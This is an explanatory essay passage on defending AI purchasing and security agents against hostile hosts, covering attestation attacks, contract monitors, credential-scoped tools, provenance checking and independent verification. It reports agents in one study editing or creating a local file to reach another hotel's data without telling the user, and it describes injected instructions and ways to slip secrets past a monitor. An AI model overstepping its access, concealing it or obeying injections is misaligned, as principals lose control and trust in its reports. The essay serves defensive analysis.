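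If the hardware is sound, the clinic knows that the right software started in protected memory, but not whether anything the software then read was true. The host can still mislead the software with false answers, as Checkoway and Shacham showed, and an attested agent can obey an injected instruction just as any other agent can. The seller may also be able to restart the agent and repeat the price search, unless the agent must register each run with a service that the seller does not control.

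In 2025, researchers showed that a person with physical access to a server could defeat the hardware protection. The Battering RAM attack used a device costing about $50 to bypass the memory protection of Intel and AMD servers with DDR4 memory. WireTap extracted the key that an Intel server uses to sign attestations. An attacker with such a key can falsely attest that an unprotected machine is protected. TEE.fail extended these attacks to newer servers with DDR5 memory. Its developers showed that it could also undermine the protection of AI programs on Nvidia chips.

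Intel and AMD replied that these products are not designed to resist attacks requiring physical access. That may satisfy a customer who rents a server from a large cloud company and mainly fears other customers or remote intruders, but it gives little reassurance to a clinic whose agent runs in the seller's building, where the seller has unlimited physical access. Attestation is therefore more useful for an agent on a neutral company's machine, which is also where Farmer and colleagues recommended in 1996 that critical decisions be made.

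| Method | What a successful check shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Execution trace | The host ran the agent correctly on the recorded inputs | False inputs and runs the host discarded |
| Signed results | Who made each offer, and that nobody has changed it | False or missing offers |
| Replication and voting | Most copies agree | False information that reached most copies |
| Attestation | The right software started on protected hardware | False inputs and physical attacks |

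None of these methods can prove that a counterparty told the truth. They are most useful for ruling out tampering, so that the principal can focus on what the agent read.

### A contract that software enforces

A principal can also assume that an adversary will turn the agent against it, and limit what the agent can do. David, Guarnieri and Gervais (2026), in *Alignment Contracts for Agentic Security Systems*, consider an agent that tests the security of a client's website, which may itself be the adversary. The client authorises up to 10,000 web requests, of two read-only types, to its own addresses. The agent may not use local files or start programs, and may send its report only to the operator's dashboard.

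A separate program, called a monitor, checks every action before it happens. The target must be in scope, the type of action must be on the allowed list and not on the forbidden list, any declared disclosure must go to an approved recipient, and the action must fit the remaining budget:

cost of this action + cost of earlier actions ≤ budget

In one example, a page on the client's site contains an instruction for the agent to send everything it has found to an outside address. The agent tries to comply, but the monitor blocks the request because the address is out of scope. The monitor does not need to detect the injection or determine why the agent made the request.

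David and colleagues prove that this works for any agent. Let P be any sequence of actions that the agent proposes, and let Run(P) be the actions that the monitor lets through. Then

Run(P) satisfies the contract, for every P

The proof starts with an empty record, which breaks no rules. The monitor adds an action only if the contract permits it after the actions already recorded, so the record still satisfies the contract after each addition. A computer has checked the proof in the proof language Lean.

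The guarantee holds only if every relevant action passes through the monitor with a correct description. It fails, for example, if a tool can reach the network by another route. Inspecting tools in advance can't replace the monitor, because no method can decide for every possible program whether it will ever attempt a forbidden action. The guarantee also doesn't protect against mistakes in the contract, which the monitor will enforce as written.

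The monitor also doesn't examine the content or timing of permitted messages. This is a serious gap when the adversary controls the system that the agent has to communicate with. A turned agent could put a secret into an ordinary request to the client's website. David and colleagues accept that if the opponent sees the whole interaction, keeping it secret is no longer a meaningful goal. The clinic's monitor could stop its agent from emailing the $180 ceiling to a stranger, but not from including it in a message to the seller.

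They report no tests of how much useful work an agent can do under such a contract, and leave this to future research. Their example suggests the contract could prevent a considerable amount of useful work. It blocks a type of request that submits data to a login page, but a security tester might need that type of request to find a real flaw. A website that loads files from other companies may not work properly unless the operator has approved every address those files come from.

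### Removing a choice from the agent

*The Stochastic Deputy* (Baig, Gillani and colleagues, 2026) assumes that the attacker fully controls which tools the agent uses and what it requests from them. The setting is a hotel-management system in which one user may have access to several hotels. In the usual design, the agent names a hotel, and the system checks that the user may see that hotel's records. An attacker who controls the agent can obtain records from every hotel the user has access to, and each request will pass the check.

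Their alternative removes the hotel's name from the request. The system uses a signed credential that the agent cannot change to determine which records to return, and it enforces this restriction below the level of the tools. Even if an attacker persuades the agent to seek another hotel's records, the agent cannot request them through the tool.

The researchers tested this with eight model configurations in 373 trials. Each agent worked for one hotel, but its user had access to three. The table shows the trials in which the user made a plausible request for another hotel's figures, for example to make a comparison.

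| Design of the tool | Trials | Trials that returned another hotel's data |
|---|---:|---:|
| Agent names the hotel | 41 | 26 |
| Agent names the hotel, with an instruction not to use others | 33 | 0 |
| Request has no field for the hotel | 56 | 12 |

With the usual design, the system served all 26 agents that tried. In the other 15 trials, the three GPT-5.6 models all declined. The instruction also seems to have worked well, but the researchers tested it here only on the GPT-5.6 models and Claude. Claude disclosed the data in all 18 trials without the instruction and in none of the 18 with it.

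In the test system, an ordinary file on the agent's machine recorded which hotel the agent was working for. In all 12 of the new design's failures, the agent used its access to the machine to substitute another hotel and did not tell the user. This happened with 11 of the 13 agents running on Gemini 3.1 Pro and one of the 13 on GPT-5.4-mini. Seven agents edited the file they had been given, and five created a new one. The first detector missed the seven edits because it looked only for a different file.

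A signed credential should block this route, because the agent does not have the key to sign a new one. The working hotel system uses such credentials, and it refused all seven requests that the researchers sent with missing or invalid credentials. They did not test whether it accepted a valid one.

Some agents also picked up a file from a different trial, so the log recorded their actions under that trial. As a result, one Claude agent appeared to have obeyed an injection although another agent had made the request. A principal investigating a turned agent could likewise blame the wrong agent if its logs identify agents only by the credentials they present.

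Baig and colleagues' formal guarantee is weaker than the experiment might suggest, because it confines the agent only to the records its credential covers, which in the test would have been those of three hotels. The 26 disclosures under the usual design would therefore not have violated it. To confine an agent to one hotel, the principal has to issue a credential that covers only that hotel. Likewise, the clinic should give its purchasing agent a credential that cannot open the payroll folder, even if the manager who sends the agent can open it.

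The guarantee also assumes that all data leaves through the protected route, that the credentials reflect what users are allowed to see, that one user's connection never passes to another user, and that nobody changes the restriction during a connection. The database in the working system cannot fully enforce the last of these.

The main measured drawback was slower database queries. A typical query took 452 milliseconds instead of 65 for a user with three hotels, and over ten seconds for users with 15 or more. The researchers attribute about 90% of the added time in the three-hotel case to a missing database index, so a system with that index might slow down much less.

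### Judging an action by the origin of its details

A fixed list of permitted actions can't always block hijacked actions without also blocking proper ones. Suppose a user who often emails a colleague, Lily, asks the agent to delete a calendar event, but the agent encounters a planted instruction to email Lily instead. If Lily's address is on the approved list, the email goes out, but removing her address would also block the emails the user wants to send her.

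*Agent-Sentry* (Sequeira, Damianakis and colleagues, 2026) uses the origin of each value in an action, such as an address or account number, to decide whether to allow the action. The system records whether each value came from the user's request, a trusted source or an outsider's text. A classifier compares the pattern with earlier runs and allows the action, blocks it or marks it as uncertain. For uncertain actions, the system checks whether the values are familiar and come from trusted sources. If that doesn't settle the matter, a separate language model compares the action with the user's request. In Lily's case, the system blocks the email because her address came from an untrusted source and the user had not asked for an email.

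On the researchers' own collection of 5,380 recorded runs, Agent-Sentry blocked 96.8% of attacks and allowed 96.4% of harmless runs. It did worse on tasks from two older benchmarks, AgentDojo and AgentDyn. The table compares its results on those tasks with those of Progent, which applies written rules to each tool request, and CaMeL, which plans the work with one model and lets only a second model read outside text. Agent-Sentry has two versions, one with a machine-learning classifier and one with simple rules derived from earlier runs.

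| System | Attacks blocked | Harmless runs allowed |
|---|---:|---:|
| Agent-Sentry, rules derived from the same runs | 94.3% | 95.1% |
| Agent-Sentry, rules derived from other runs of these benchmarks | 93.2% | 87.1% |
| Agent-Sentry, rules derived from the researchers' own collection | 95.0% | 79.1% |
| Agent-Sentry, classifier trained on the researchers' own collection | 90.9% | 64.4% |
| Progent | 88.4% | 93.7% |
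| CaMeL | 99.3% | 31.0% |

The figures in the top row, which also appear in the paper's abstract, come from testing the rules on the same runs used to create them. The researchers argue that this makes the comparison with Progent and CaMeL fair, because the people who wrote those systems' policies also knew the tools and data. For a principal sending an agent to an unfamiliar platform, the results from a different collection of runs matter more. In that collection, the trained classifier stopped more than a third of harmless runs.

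CaMeL showed a stronger form of the same trade-off, blocking nearly every attack but also preventing more than two-thirds of the harmless work. It took 26.6 seconds per run, compared with about 4 or 5 for the others. The percentages are fairly rough because the two benchmarks supplied only 126 harmless runs.

Agent-Sentry gives no guarantee like that of David and colleagues. It also depends on the agent more than the other two designs do, because the agent reports where each value came from. The system checks some of these reports against the original text, but Sequeira and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker may still be able to influence them. The tests replayed recorded attacks, so they don't show how well the system would resist an opponent who kept adjusting an attack until it worked.

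### What a restricted agent can still do

If the clinic combines these designs, its agent can contact only approved sellers, open only the purchasing folder and spend at most $36,000, enough for 200 chairs at $180 each. A turned agent can't send the payroll file to anyone or order 20,000 chairs. But it can still follow every rule and pay $180 for a chair that the seller would have sold for $140, as in the price-search example.

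Tighter limits reduce this loss but also rule out good purchases. If the clinic lowers the maximum to $150, the agent can overpay by at most $10 a chair when the seller would accept $140. But if no seller will go below $160, the agent buys nothing, even though the clinic would gladly have paid that price.

An opponent can also influence the principal through the agent's report, without changing the agent's actions. If the agent wrongly reports that every rival is out of stock, the clinic may approve the seller's price itself. Agent-Sentry explicitly excludes attacks that change only what the agent writes, such as a misleading summary. It also can't reliably stop a payment based on a fake invoice that looks just like a real one. When the user has asked the agent to pay the invoice, the payment matches the request and only the account number is wrong.

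In these cases, the principal needs information that did not come through the opponent.

### Confirming a result independently

The clinic could call a rival seller to ask whether it has chairs in stock, using a number from an old invoice rather than one from the agent's report, which the original seller might have supplied. Before paying a new account, the clinic could confirm the details with a contact it already knew. These checks work whether the agent was hijacked, believed a lie or made a mistake.

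Checking more sources does not help if they all depend on the adversary. A second agent that reads the seller's page may only repeat the first agent's error. Opening the page in an ordinary browser can reveal that the site shows agents and people different content, but not whether the content is true. The clinic has to trace each important claim to its origin and check it with someone else who would know.

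Some facts have no independent source. Only the seller knows the lowest price it would accept, so the clinic can't confirm directly that $180 was a good deal, but it can ask other sellers for quotes. If two of them offer similar chairs for $150, the clinic has a reason to refuse the deal, even if it never learns what went wrong in the negotiation.

Checking everything would remove much of the benefit of sending an agent. Suppose a check costs c, catches a fraction d of bad results and prevents a loss of L each time it does. It is worth making if

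p > c / (d × L)

where p is the probability of a bad result. If a few telephone calls cost the clinic $30 and catch 80% of bad deals that would each lose $8,000, they are worthwhile when more than about 0.5% of deals are bad. That is a low threshold for an agent that has just negotiated on an opponent's website. For a $20 purchase, the calls would cost more than they could save.

The check also has to come before the principal acts, because money paid to a false account may not be recoverable. NIST's 1999 guide describes a suitable division of labour. A "window shopping" agent visits sellers and looks for goods that meet its owner's criteria, but has no authority to pay or sign anything. If it finds something, another agent on the owner's machine, or on a machine the owner trusts, completes the sale. The owner can tolerate losing the first agent, and the evidence of the sale stays out of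 the seller's hands.

### Whether to use agents in sensitive work

The AI Now Institute thinks some work is too sensitive even for restricted agents. After its Friendly Fire demonstration, it advised organisations not to use AI agents in cyber defence, national security or critical infrastructure. It recommends against using any agent that reads untrusted data to inform security or safety decisions, even if the agent can't run code or reach a critical system. On that view, a window-shopping agent would be unsuitable for such work because its report alone can cause harm. The institute also doubts that human review of the agent's actions could make restricted use safe.

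The designs for limiting agents address part of this argument. The institute is pessimistic mainly because models can't reliably separate instructions from data, but both David and colleagues and Baig and colleagues assume that the model may fail completely. If their other assumptions hold, a successful injection still can't take the agent beyond its limits. Telephoning a rival also differs from approving a command on a screen, because the person gets new information instead of judging what the agent has provided.

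Limits on an agent's actions do not address the institute's objection to relying on its output. The clinic can compare quotes before it buys, and the worst likely outcome is that it overpays for chairs. But if a hospital sends an agent to inspect a network for intruders and the agent reports that the network is clean, the hospital may have no other source to check the report against, and a false report could leave an attacker inside for months. The hospital could use the agent to find problems that its staff then confirm, but it should still carry out its ordinary inspection if the agent finds none.
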